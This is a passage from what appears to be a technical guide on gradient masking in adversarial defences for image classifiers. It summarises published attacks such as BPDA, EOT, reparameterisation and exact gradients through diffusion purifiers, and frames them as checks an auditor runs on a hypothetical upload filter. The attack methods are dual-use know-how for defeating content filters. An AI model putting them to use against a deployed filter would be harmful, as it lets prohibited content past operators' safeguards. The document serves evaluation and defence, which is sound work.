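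A model's robustness can therefore depend heavily on when the developer saves it. Wong and colleagues let one plain FGSM run finish and stopped another before it collapsed. The finished model had 85.18% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.00% under PGD. The model from the stopped run had 71.14% and 38.86%. A developer who chose between them by accuracy on unaltered pictures would pick the one with no robustness. A run can also collapse and recover several times, as *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports for training that used short bursts of PGD after each collapse.

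Detecting the collapse takes little computation. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one small batch of training images at the end of each epoch and looked for a sudden fall in accuracy.

Single-step training doesn't always produce masking. Wong and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with FGSM from random starts and checked it with exact verification, which determines for each picture whether any permitted change fools the model. At ε = 0.1, they proved 96.8% of the test pictures robust, compared with 96.7% for the same network trained with PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 by adding a penalty for low gradient alignment, although this took about three times as long as FGSM training.

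### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation produces masking through the size of a network's raw scores, or logits. A network usually turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Papernot and colleagues proposed the defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It works as follows:

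1. The developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. The developer records its probabilities for every training picture, for example an 80% chance that a digit is a 7.
3. A second network learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same high temperature.
4. The developer deploys the second network at a temperature of 1.

Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut the success rate of their attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.37 percentage points.

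*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained the drop. During training, the second network's scores are divided by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Deployment removes the division but keeps the large scores. In their digit classifiers, the absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. If the correct class leads by 5 points in an ordinary network, the lead becomes about 500, and each wrong class gets a probability of roughly 10⁻²¹⁷. The computer rounds this to zero, as it did with the scaled weights in the two-input example. Papernot and colleagues had plotted the gradients vanishing at higher temperatures, but presented this as evidence for the defence.

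Their attack changes a few pixels to fully black or fully white. The original version chose pixels by their effect on the raw scores. This avoids the vanishing gradient, but it weights a change in the score of a very unlikely class as heavily as a change in the score of the leading class. Larger scores make this error worse.

Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again, used the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of pictures, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, though they caution that they had adjusted the attack for distilled networks.

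Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature from 1 to 100 in a second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The defense's original developers had found that their attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose. With a stronger attack, Carlini and Wagner found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example, so higher temperatures had made the older attack fail more often without moving the adversarial examples farther away.

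### Logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues proposed a different way to control the scores in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Their main method adds a penalty to the usual loss whenever a picture and its adversarial version receive different scores:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f gives the scores, D measures how far apart they are, and λ is the penalty's weight. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 16/255 under an attack targeting a particular wrong class, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training without the penalty.

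Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started with the developers' test code. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. Their plots showed that the loss close to test images was sometimes lower and bumpier than in an ordinary network. The gradients still led to adversarial examples, but PGD needed more steps to find them. This case therefore lies somewhere between masking and an attack that stopped too early.

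The developers accepted the result for the model they had published but said that the 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. The two figures may therefore describe different models. An auditor cannot confirm or refute a claim about one model by testing a similar one.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found clearer masking in two other methods from the same paper. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of two unaltered pictures, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. Neither needs adversarial examples during training, so both take less computation. The table gives the accuracy of digit classifiers at ε = 0.3. SPSA is an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

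| Training method | SPSA | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 larger steps | The same, from 10,000 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 44.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 54.1% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 92.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The loss around a picture in the first two models can have many peaks. PGD climbs the nearest one and stays there, even if the model still classifies the picture correctly at that point. In a ten-class problem, a loss above −log 0.1, or about 2.3, guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have a higher one. Mosbach and colleagues found pictures for which only a few starting points led to a peak above this threshold.

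This is why the number of starts mattered so much. If each start succeeds with probability q, then r independent starts find an adversarial example with probability 1 − (1 − q)ʳ. With q = 0.001, a single start almost always fails, but at least one of 10,000 succeeds 99.995% of the time. SPSA did better than the standard PGD attack but still missed most of the weakness, because it has to climb the same uneven loss surface. An auditor should not treat the failure of an attack that does not use the model's gradients as proof that nothing is wrong.

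Adversarial logit pairing did better than similar methods that need less computation. Without any other adversarial training, it kept 88.9% accuracy on the digits under the strongest attack, slightly more than PGD training. Mosbach and colleagues could not say whether the improvement was real robustness or another effect of the uneven loss. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, they attacked a model that Kannan and colleagues had released and lowered its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%.

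### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can influence the trained model. This makes it harder to tell from the model whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Developers usually achieve it during training by limiting each record's gradient to a maximum length C and adding random noise with a standard deviation of σC. These gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, so the method is not designed to change the input gradients that an attacker uses.

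Tursynbek and colleagues had reported that some privacy settings also appeared to make models more robust. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, repeated the comparison with two kinds of digit classifier, one of which used the same architecture as Tursynbek and colleagues. On that classifier, with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, PGD at ε = 0.3 stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached a success rate of 100%, which can look like robustness. The other classifier, based on an older design called LeNet, showed no such plateau, and more noise at C = 10 made it easier to attack.

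To distinguish robustness from masking, Boenisch and colleagues used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label, and transfer attacks between private and ordinary models. They concluded that the private models were no more robust than ordinary ones, and possibly less so, and that some privacy settings had masked the gradients.

The amount of noise added during training may explain this. At C = 10 and σ = 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 30, compared with 1.3 at the mildest private setting. If most gradients are already shorter than C, raising C adds noise without preserving much more information from the data. The noise could then push the weights to extreme values, where the loss is flat or erratic. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the privacy settings alone do not determine the result, since it differs between the two classifiers.

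Many developers who train with differential privacy will not intend to claim that their models are robust. The risk arises later, when someone runs a standard attack on the model, sees the attack fail, and claims that the model is also robust.

### What multi-step training has shown

Adversarial training with many PGD steps has held up much better than these methods. Misleading gradients close to the original picture are no longer enough to lower the training loss, because PGD moves out of that region and recomputes the gradient. To mislead PGD, the model would need unhelpful gradients along most of the attack's path.

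In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) in their tests. AutoAttack lowered that figure by about three points. The drop would probably have been much larger if PGD had been missing most of the model's weaknesses.

The evidence is even better for small models. Wong and colleagues examined a digit classifier trained with 40-step PGD. At ε = 0.1, it kept 97.66% accuracy under a PGD attack, and they proved that 96.7% of the test images were robust. The attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at most about 1% of the images. They could not finish the same calculation at ε = 0.3, or for networks trained on larger datasets.

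The 47% figure for CIFAR-10 is only an upper bound for one model at one budget. Mosbach and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with ten-step PGD at twice that budget, ε = 16/255. Its accuracy was 16.0% under a ten-step attack, 7.6% under an attack with 400 larger steps, and 6.7% when that attack used 100 random starts. Most of the drop came from using more and larger steps, so the ten-step attack was probably just too weak. But a developer who tested the model with the same attack used in training would have reported more than twice its accuracy under the stronger attacks.

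Training with more than one step can also collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw catastrophic overfitting in models trained with two-step PGD, at larger budgets than with FGSM. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) claims that multi-step training in general still suffers from the degenerate minimum. The small drop under AutoAttack suggests that any such effect is mild in Mądry and colleagues' model at its usual budget.

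The best RobustBench model in Bunzel's 2026 count scores 75.28%, far above the 47% of 2018. That result is not evidence about another developer's model, even one trained with a similar method.

### What the developer should disclose

Suppose the developer of the upload filter tells an auditor that the filter is "adversarially trained" at 8/255. That description fits both a model trained with ten-step PGD, which kept about 50% accuracy in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, and a collapsed FGSM model, which kept none. Speed also gives the developer a reason to choose single-step training such as FGSM, despite the greater risk. In Wong and colleagues' comparison, single-step training took 12 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 69.

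The auditor needs to know which attack the developer trained against, including its budget, number of steps, step size and starting point. The auditor should also ask about a raised softmax temperature, penalties on the scores and noise added for privacy, because the developer may not consider them relevant to robustness.

The developer should also hand over the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and explain how they chose the one they deployed. The auditor can then run a short PGD attack on each checkpoint. If accuracy under FGSM jumps while accuracy under PGD falls to zero, the model has collapsed, and the auditor can see whether the deployed copy comes from before or after that point. Passing this check rules out only a complete collapse. The logit-squeezing model would have passed, since its accuracy under the standard PGD attack was 70.6%.

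A description of the training method cannot replace tests on the deployed model, because the same method can give very different results. Wong and colleagues trained digit classifiers ten times with the randomised single-step method of Tramèr and colleagues, changing only the random seed. The average robust accuracy was 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36.06 percentage points. If the developer retrains the filter, even with identical settings, the auditor has to test it again.

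## How preprocessing and randomness produce masked gradients

A developer can mask a trained classifier's gradients without retraining it by altering each image before classification. The combined model is f(g(x)), where f is the unchanged classifier and g is the preprocessing step that causes the masking. The gradient of g may be zero or random, or it may vanish or explode in a long computation. Athalye and colleagues found a way to recover a usable gradient in each of these cases.

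### A rounding example

Suppose the upload filter's developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10 (with halves going up), hoping to erase an attacker's small changes. Take a picture with only two values, on the scale from 0 to 255, and a classifier that computes the margin

m = x₁ − x₂ − 5

The classifier labels the picture prohibited if m is positive and permitted if m is negative. The picture (102, 88) is prohibited. Rounding turns it into (100, 90), which has a margin of m = 5, so the filter correctly labels it prohibited.

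If an attacker raises x₁ from 102 to 102.5, it still rounds to 100 and the margin stays the same. As with Goodfellow's staircase, the gradient is zero except where the rounding jumps, such as at 95 and 105, so PGD never moves from the original picture. Starting from a random point doesn't give PGD a gradient either, although with only two values that point might happen to be an adversarial example. But the picture (94, 96) is an adversarial example within the budget of 8 levels. It rounds to (90, 100), which has a margin of −15, so the filter lets it through.

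Rounding does not reliably move the mistakes farther away, either. For a second prohibited picture, (96, 84), it brings them closer:

| Picture | Smallest change that fools the classifier alone | Smallest change that fools it after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (102, 88) | 5 levels | 7 levels |
| (96, 84) | 4 levels | 2 levels |

### Non-differentiable steps and BPDA

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gives the attacker a gradient in such cases. The attacker runs the picture through the real defence, including the rounding. To compute the gradient, the attacker then replaces the rounding with a smooth function that has nearly the same output. If g barely changes the picture, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

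∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), computed at z = g(x)

In the example, PGD follows this gradient by lowering x₁ and raising x₂. With steps of 2 levels, it moves to (100, 90), (98, 92) and (96, 94). All three round to (100, 90), so the loss does not change. The fourth step reaches (94, 96), which fools the filter. The true gradient is zero at all of these points, but the approximate one points in a useful direction.

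The attacker must keep the real rounding in the forward pass. An attack that ignored the rounding could stop at (97, 93), which fools the classifier without the filter, but the filter would round this to (100, 90), which the classifier labels correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth replacement in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

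Thermometer encoding, the defence by Buckman and colleagues, has the same problem as rounding. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, and each digit switches abruptly from 0 to 1 as the value passes a threshold. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced the digit with threshold k/10 by

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

which rises gradually above the threshold. The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for ordinary adversarial training. The developers had trained their model against a weak attack, which did not prepare it for a stronger one.

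Guo and colleagues tried five image transformations on ImageNet, including JPEG compression and rounding colours to fewer levels. The most elaborate transformation rebuilt the picture from small patches of unaltered pictures. In their tests, the best transformations kept accuracy above 60%. Athalye and colleagues replaced JPEG compression and colour reduction with the identity function when computing gradients. For the random transformations, they combined BPDA with averaging. Their attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% and produced the chosen wrong label every time.

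### Random transformations and EOT

Some defences apply a different random transformation t each time they classify a picture. Expectation over transformation (EOT) follows the average gradient over many such transformations:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ f(tᵢ(x))

Here t₁ to t_k are k random draws of the transformation. To see why averaging matters, suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.1 and does so 84% of the time.

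Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off some of a network's neurons whenever it classifies a picture. They tested it with a single gradient step, computed for one random draw. Athalye and colleagues combined ten draws at every step and took many steps. They also had to fix a numerical problem, because the defence divided by numbers close to zero, which made the gradients explode. On CIFAR-10, accuracy then fell to 0% at ε = 0.031.

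EOT has to draw new random transformations at every step. Xie and colleagues had tested their random resizing and padding by optimising images against a small, fixed set of transformations. The resulting changes overfitted to that set and often failed under other transformations. EOT succeeded because it avoided this overfitting.

### Optimisation loops and reparameterisation

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture of a digit. For each input picture x, the defence searches for the z that makes G(z) closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. The developers expected this to remove the attacker's changes, because G has learned to produce ordinary digits.

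The search takes many steps of gradient descent, and a direct attack has to compute gradients through all of them. When the developers tried this, the attack caused errors on at most 30% of pictures, even with no limit on how much it could change them. An attack with no such limit should make any classifier fail completely, so Athalye and colleagues concluded that the gradients were broken.

They avoided the search by reparameterisation. The attacker writes the picture as x = h(z), where h produces only pictures that the preprocessing step leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). For Defense-GAN, the generator itself can serve as h. The attacker looks for a z that minimises

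‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the new picture close to the original. The second is low when the classifier gets the new picture wrong, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The gradient now passes through the generator only once. This attack found an adversarial example for every picture, and the average change was only 1.46 times as large as for the undefended classifier.

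However, the attack assumes that the defence's search is perfect. In practice the search is imprecise and shifts the attacker's picture slightly, which often makes the picture harmless. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA against the actual defence and succeeded on only 45% of pictures. The defence's remaining 55% accuracy comes from flaws in the search, so a small change to the search or the attack could remove it.

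### The ICLR 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues carried out these attacks as part of a systematic test of defences in papers accepted in 2018 by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. They selected the defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, which excluded two with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They also included a method for detecting adversarial examples, which Ma and colleagues had developed but not proposed as a defence. They tested the resulting nine methods under the threat models their developers had chosen.

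| Method | Data and budget | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (Buckman) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | shattered | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | shattered | 5% |
| Image transformations (Guo) | ImageNet, 0.005 (ℓ2) | shattered | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | stochastic | 0% |
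| Random resizing and padding (Xie) | ImageNet, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend (Song) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (Samangouei) | MNIST, 0.005 (ℓ2) | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD (Mądry) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training (Na) | CIFAR-10, 0.015 (ℓ∞) | none found | 15% |

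Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. They could not refute the claims made for the other two defenses. Na and colleagues, who proposed one of those two, had claimed only 16% accuracy under attack because they had already tested it with a strong attack.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each picture with a more probable one nearby. Its developers reported 46% accuracy and dismissed a direct attack as too difficult because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%. The table gives figures for each preprocessing method alone, but some developers had also combined theirs with adversarial training. For PixelDefend, the combination was no more robust than adversarial training alone.

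The detection method measures how far a picture is from its nearest neighbours inside the network. The gradient is misleading here because altering the picture can change which neighbours are nearest. Athalye and colleagues did not need a gradient through the detector, because they ignored it and made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

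The nine methods come from a single conference, so seven out of nine is not a reliable estimate of how many of today's defences mask their gradients. But all nine had passed peer review, and their developers had argued that they would withstand white-box attacks, so auditors still need to test published defences.

### Diffusion-based purification

Later defences clean pictures with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed the best-known one, DiffPure. It first adds random noise η to the picture:

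x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

The number α is between 0 and 1, and a lower α means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise must be strong enough to obscure the attacker's changes but weak enough to leave the object recognisable. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of altered pictures closer to that of unaltered ones. This result supports the method but does not guarantee the correct label for any particular picture.

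DiffPure combines randomness with a long computation. An ordinary backward pass has to store the results of every denoising step, which quickly takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but a computer can solve the equation only approximately. Under AutoAttack with EOT, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, while the best comparable adversarially trained model without extra data had 65.24%.

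Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, approximated the purifier with a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and computed gradients directly through that surrogate. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate. They found similar drops for other purifiers, including GDMP, whose accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under the surrogate attack.

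BPDA broke the purifiers of 2018 but was one of the weakest attacks on newer diffusion purifiers, probably because the identity function is a poor replacement for a diffusion model. *Keep It Real* (2025), which tests attacks on purifiers, shows that a diffusion purifier can return visibly different pictures for the same input. Lee and Kim recommend computing the gradient through the whole defence, or through a surrogate when memory runs out.

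Measured accuracy depends on the choice of attack as well as the gradient. With the same surrogate, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised defences, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) points out that Nie and colleagues sometimes found this version less effective than the standard one.

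Nie and colleagues also tested a version of DiffPure with much less randomness in the denoising. It kept only 39.86% accuracy, which they took as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence. But randomness may instead have weakened their attack, since later attacks reduced the fully random version to almost the same accuracy.

### Exact gradients through a purifier

Gradient checkpointing lets an attacker compute exact gradients with limited memory. The attacker saves the image and the random noise at each denoising step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, report that this takes about twice as long as an ordinary backward pass, but GPU memory use does not grow with the number of steps. They found that the results matched ordinary gradients to within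 about one part in a million.

Using exact gradients, Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images to 41.76%, compared with 86.08% under BPDA. Accuracy fell even lower, to 6.08%, for a purifier that takes 1,500 steps guided by an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to realistic pictures. Under BPDA, that purifier's accuracy was 49.80%. They had to retrain it with smoother components before testing it, so the 6.08% does not directly measure the original, for which its developers had reported 54.9%.

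Published robust accuracy figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 now vary widely. One comes from *DiffAttack* (2023), which proposed an attack that also tries to make the purification process reconstruct the image inaccurately.

| Test | Gradient | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | adjoint | PGD | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | PGD | 46.84% |
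| *DiffAttack*, as first reported | memory-saving method with an extra loss | DiffAttack | 46.88% |
| Du and colleagues, repeating DiffAttack | the same | DiffAttack | 61.57% |
| Du and colleagues | BPDA | PGD | 86.08% |
| Du and colleagues | exact | PGD | 41.76% |

The lowest figures are still far above zero, so purification may provide some real robustness. But these figures are upper bounds, and the stronger tests do not support the original claim that DiffPure outperforms adversarial training.

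Correct gradients take a lot of computing. *Keep It Real* describes an attack on a purifier with only nine steps. The attack took two high-end graphics processors two days for 64 images and left a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%. Many developers therefore still use approximations. *NADD* (2026) tested a new purifier with the surrogate method, which it calls the most precise approximation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) used BPDA with EOT because exact gradients would have taken too much computing. Its results could be much too optimistic, given what Du and colleagues found for images, but the gap may be different for sound.

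Exact gradients do not guarantee a strong attack either. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which covers purifiers for the web pages that AI agents view, used exact gradients for everything except JPEG compression. Running the attack for longer and adding a restart lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another, on which the original attack had stopped too early.

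A test can also lose part of the gradient through a software setting. Some purifiers clean a picture by following a gradient of their own, so an attacker has to compute the gradient of a gradient. *TARO* (2026) warns that standard software discards the information needed for this unless the tester sets it to keep that information. Without that setting, the attack still runs, but it treats the purifier's gradient as a constant and is no longer a true white-box attack. An auditor who receives only the final accuracy would not notice the problem.

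### Counting errors in a random defence

Part of the disagreement over DiffPure concerns what counts as a successful attack. A random defence may classify the same altered picture correctly once and wrongly the next time. Du and colleagues argue that stopping an attack at the first wrong answer overstates its success, because that answer may have been luck. They saved the altered pictures, purified each one 50 times and used the average prediction. This raised DiffPure's measured accuracy under DiffAttack from 46.88% to 61.57%. In three trials on the same 60 images, the standard deviation of the accuracy also fell, from 5.36 points with one purification per picture to 1.67 points with 50.

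Other researchers think that testing with a single purification makes the defence look too strong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly, and that diffusion-based purification "collapses" once a test accounts for this. They blame inaccurate gradients for the rest of its apparent robustness. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, also criticise tests with one purification, and add that EOT itself can mislead an attack. If the gradients from half of the random draws favour brightening a pixel and those from the other half favour darkening it, the average gradient is close to zero, although either change might fool half of the draws. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool.

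Averaging predictions over many purifications and checking whether any single attempt succeeds can give opposite results for the same picture. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts an altered picture in 30% of purifications. Averaged over 50 purifications, the prediction will usually be correct, and the picture counts as robust. But an uploader who submits it ten times will get it through at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The chance of at least one success matters more for a website where one success is enough to publish the picture. The developer's threat model should therefore state how often an attacker may try.

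### A differentiable front end that misleads attacks

All these defences contain something that might make an auditor suspicious, such as rounding, randomness or a long loop. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found severe masking without any of them. They placed a small, fully differentiable denoising network in front of a trained classifier. The network had a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients to flow. They kept the classifier fixed and trained only the denoising network on PGD examples, very slowly and for at most one pass through the data.

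The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. The classifier, ResNet-18, had not received any adversarial training of its own.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | 1% | not needed |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three such models, one chosen at random each time | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end changes images so little that an attacker using BPDA can ignore it when computing the gradient, and this attack was enough to break the model. Adversarial training with PGD usually produces some real robustness, but here the trained model withstood PGD attacks and had almost no real robustness. Boytsov and colleagues looked for numerical errors that might explain the result and found none. They documented the masking but did not establish how the front end causes it.

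A full run of AutoAttack would still have exposed the single model, because Square Attack does not use gradients. Choosing at random between three models removed this safeguard, since a change in the output could come from either the altered input or a switch of models. When Boytsov and colleagues also used classifiers that had received mild adversarial training, the random ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks for random defences followed by Square Attack, far above the 75.28% of the best RobustBench model in Bunzel's count. When they then computed adversarial examples on the classifiers without the front ends and tested them on the whole ensemble, its accuracy fell to 18.2%.

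AutoAttack failed only when the randomized models also masked their gradients. Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles from three different kinds of network, none with a front end. One ensemble kept 64% accuracy under ordinary PGD, but AutoAttack reduced it to 29%, about the average for its three members when attacked separately.

RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but developers can still run AutoAttack on them. The software then prints an easily missed warning that suggests using its version for randomised defences, which contains only gradient attacks and so leaves out Square Attack. A developer may not know that the model is randomised. Some networks switch off random neurons during training and keep doing so during testing if someone forgets to change a setting. An auditor can check for this by submitting the same picture several times and comparing the scores.

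## Warning signs in reported results

A developer's own results can show, before anyone runs a new test, that an attack failed for some reason other than the model's robustness. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, each a result that would be impossible, or at least very unlikely, if the attacks had found every adversarial example.

### The five signs

One sign of gradient masking is that a single-step attack such as FGSM lowers accuracy more than an iterative attack such as PGD. PGD should do at least as well, and when it doesn't, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss where the model's answer is still correct. Similarly, two gradient steps caused fewer errors on the adversarially trained Inception model than a random step followed by a single gradient step.

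A black-box attack that beats the white-box attacks is also a warning sign. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong. The denoising front end that Boytsov and colleagues trained is an extreme case because it withstood PGD but not Square Attack.

The developer's choice of black-box attack affects whether this sign appears. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined k-Winners-Take-All, a defence by Xiao and colleagues. Each layer of the network keeps its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, which deliberately makes the gradient useless. Xiao and colleagues tested it with adversarial examples computed on a separately trained copy and called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues reply that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less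 than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of less than about 50% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues claimed 50.0% for the adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture at each step of their attack.

An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the input with one from another category. If such an attack fails on some inputs, the search is at fault. Tramèr and colleagues noticed this problem in a speech recognition defence by Yang and colleagues, which flags a recording if the transcript of its first part doesn't match the start of the full transcript. Yang and colleagues' own unlimited attack did not always fool the detector. A corrected attack fooled it every time, and the typical change was only slightly larger than for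 an undefended system (46 against 41, on a scale of 65,536 sound levels).

If random sampling finds an adversarial example where a gradient attack found none, the gradient attack is probably not working properly, even if the sampling took 100,000 tries within the perturbation budget. The effects of random changes to thousands of pixel values mostly cancel out, so random sampling is a very inefficient way to search.

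This sign can also appear because a randomised classifier gives inconsistent answers. Tramèr and colleagues tested a randomised digit classifier proposed by Li and colleagues, and lowered its accuracy below 50% by trying a few thousand random changes per picture. They then found that it misclassified even unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, 100 attempts with the same unaltered picture produce at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, so the random search had mostly exposed the classifier's inconsistency.

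Finally, a much larger perturbation budget should clearly raise the attack's success rate. Every change allowed at a budget of 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, though it may stay level for a while. If accuracy under attack barely changes even at a much larger budget, the attack is probably not using the larger budget.

### A misread curve

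A developer can check for the last of these signs by plotting accuracy under attack against the size of the budget. Verma and Swami did so for a defence that combines many small networks. Each network answers a different yes-or-no question about the picture, and the defence chooses the category that best matches the pattern of answers. Accuracy fell as the budget grew, which they took as crucial evidence that the defence did not mask its gradients. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the defence did mask its gradients.

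Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can set every value to exactly 0.5 and turn any picture into the same grey square. A classifier without randomness always assigns that square to the same category, so with ten equally common categories, true robust accuracy at this budget is at most 10%. The true figure is probably close to zero, because the attacker can also blend the original equally with any other picture without changing any value by more than 0.5. The attack had missed adversarial examples for at least three quarters of the pictures it reported as robust.

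The grey square shows only that the attack was unreliable on this model, which might still have been robust at smaller budgets. Tramèr and colleagues found the reason in the code, which computed the loss through a numerically very unstable sequence: it applied a squashing function to each network's output, took a logarithm, applied the softmax, and took another logarithm. They removed the unnecessary steps and used a different loss, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 from the 57% the developers had reported to below 20%. Aiming the attack at each wrong category in turn, from five random starts, lowered it to below 5%.

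An auditor of the upload filter can apply the same check. At a budget of 128/255, an attacker can change every pixel value to 128, which turns every picture into the same grey image. The filter then gives every picture the same answer, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of test pictures in the most common category. The developer should extend the accuracy curve to at least this budget.

### Other inconsistencies

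The defence by Verma and Swami was one of 13 that Tramèr and colleagues chose from recent papers at three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). They reduced the accuracy of all 13 substantially below what had been claimed, although most of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. An evaluation can therefore include an adaptive attack and still greatly overstate robustness. The 13 defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general.

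Several of the original papers contained results that did not fit together, even where none of the five signs was obvious:

| Defence | What looked wrong | Claim | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
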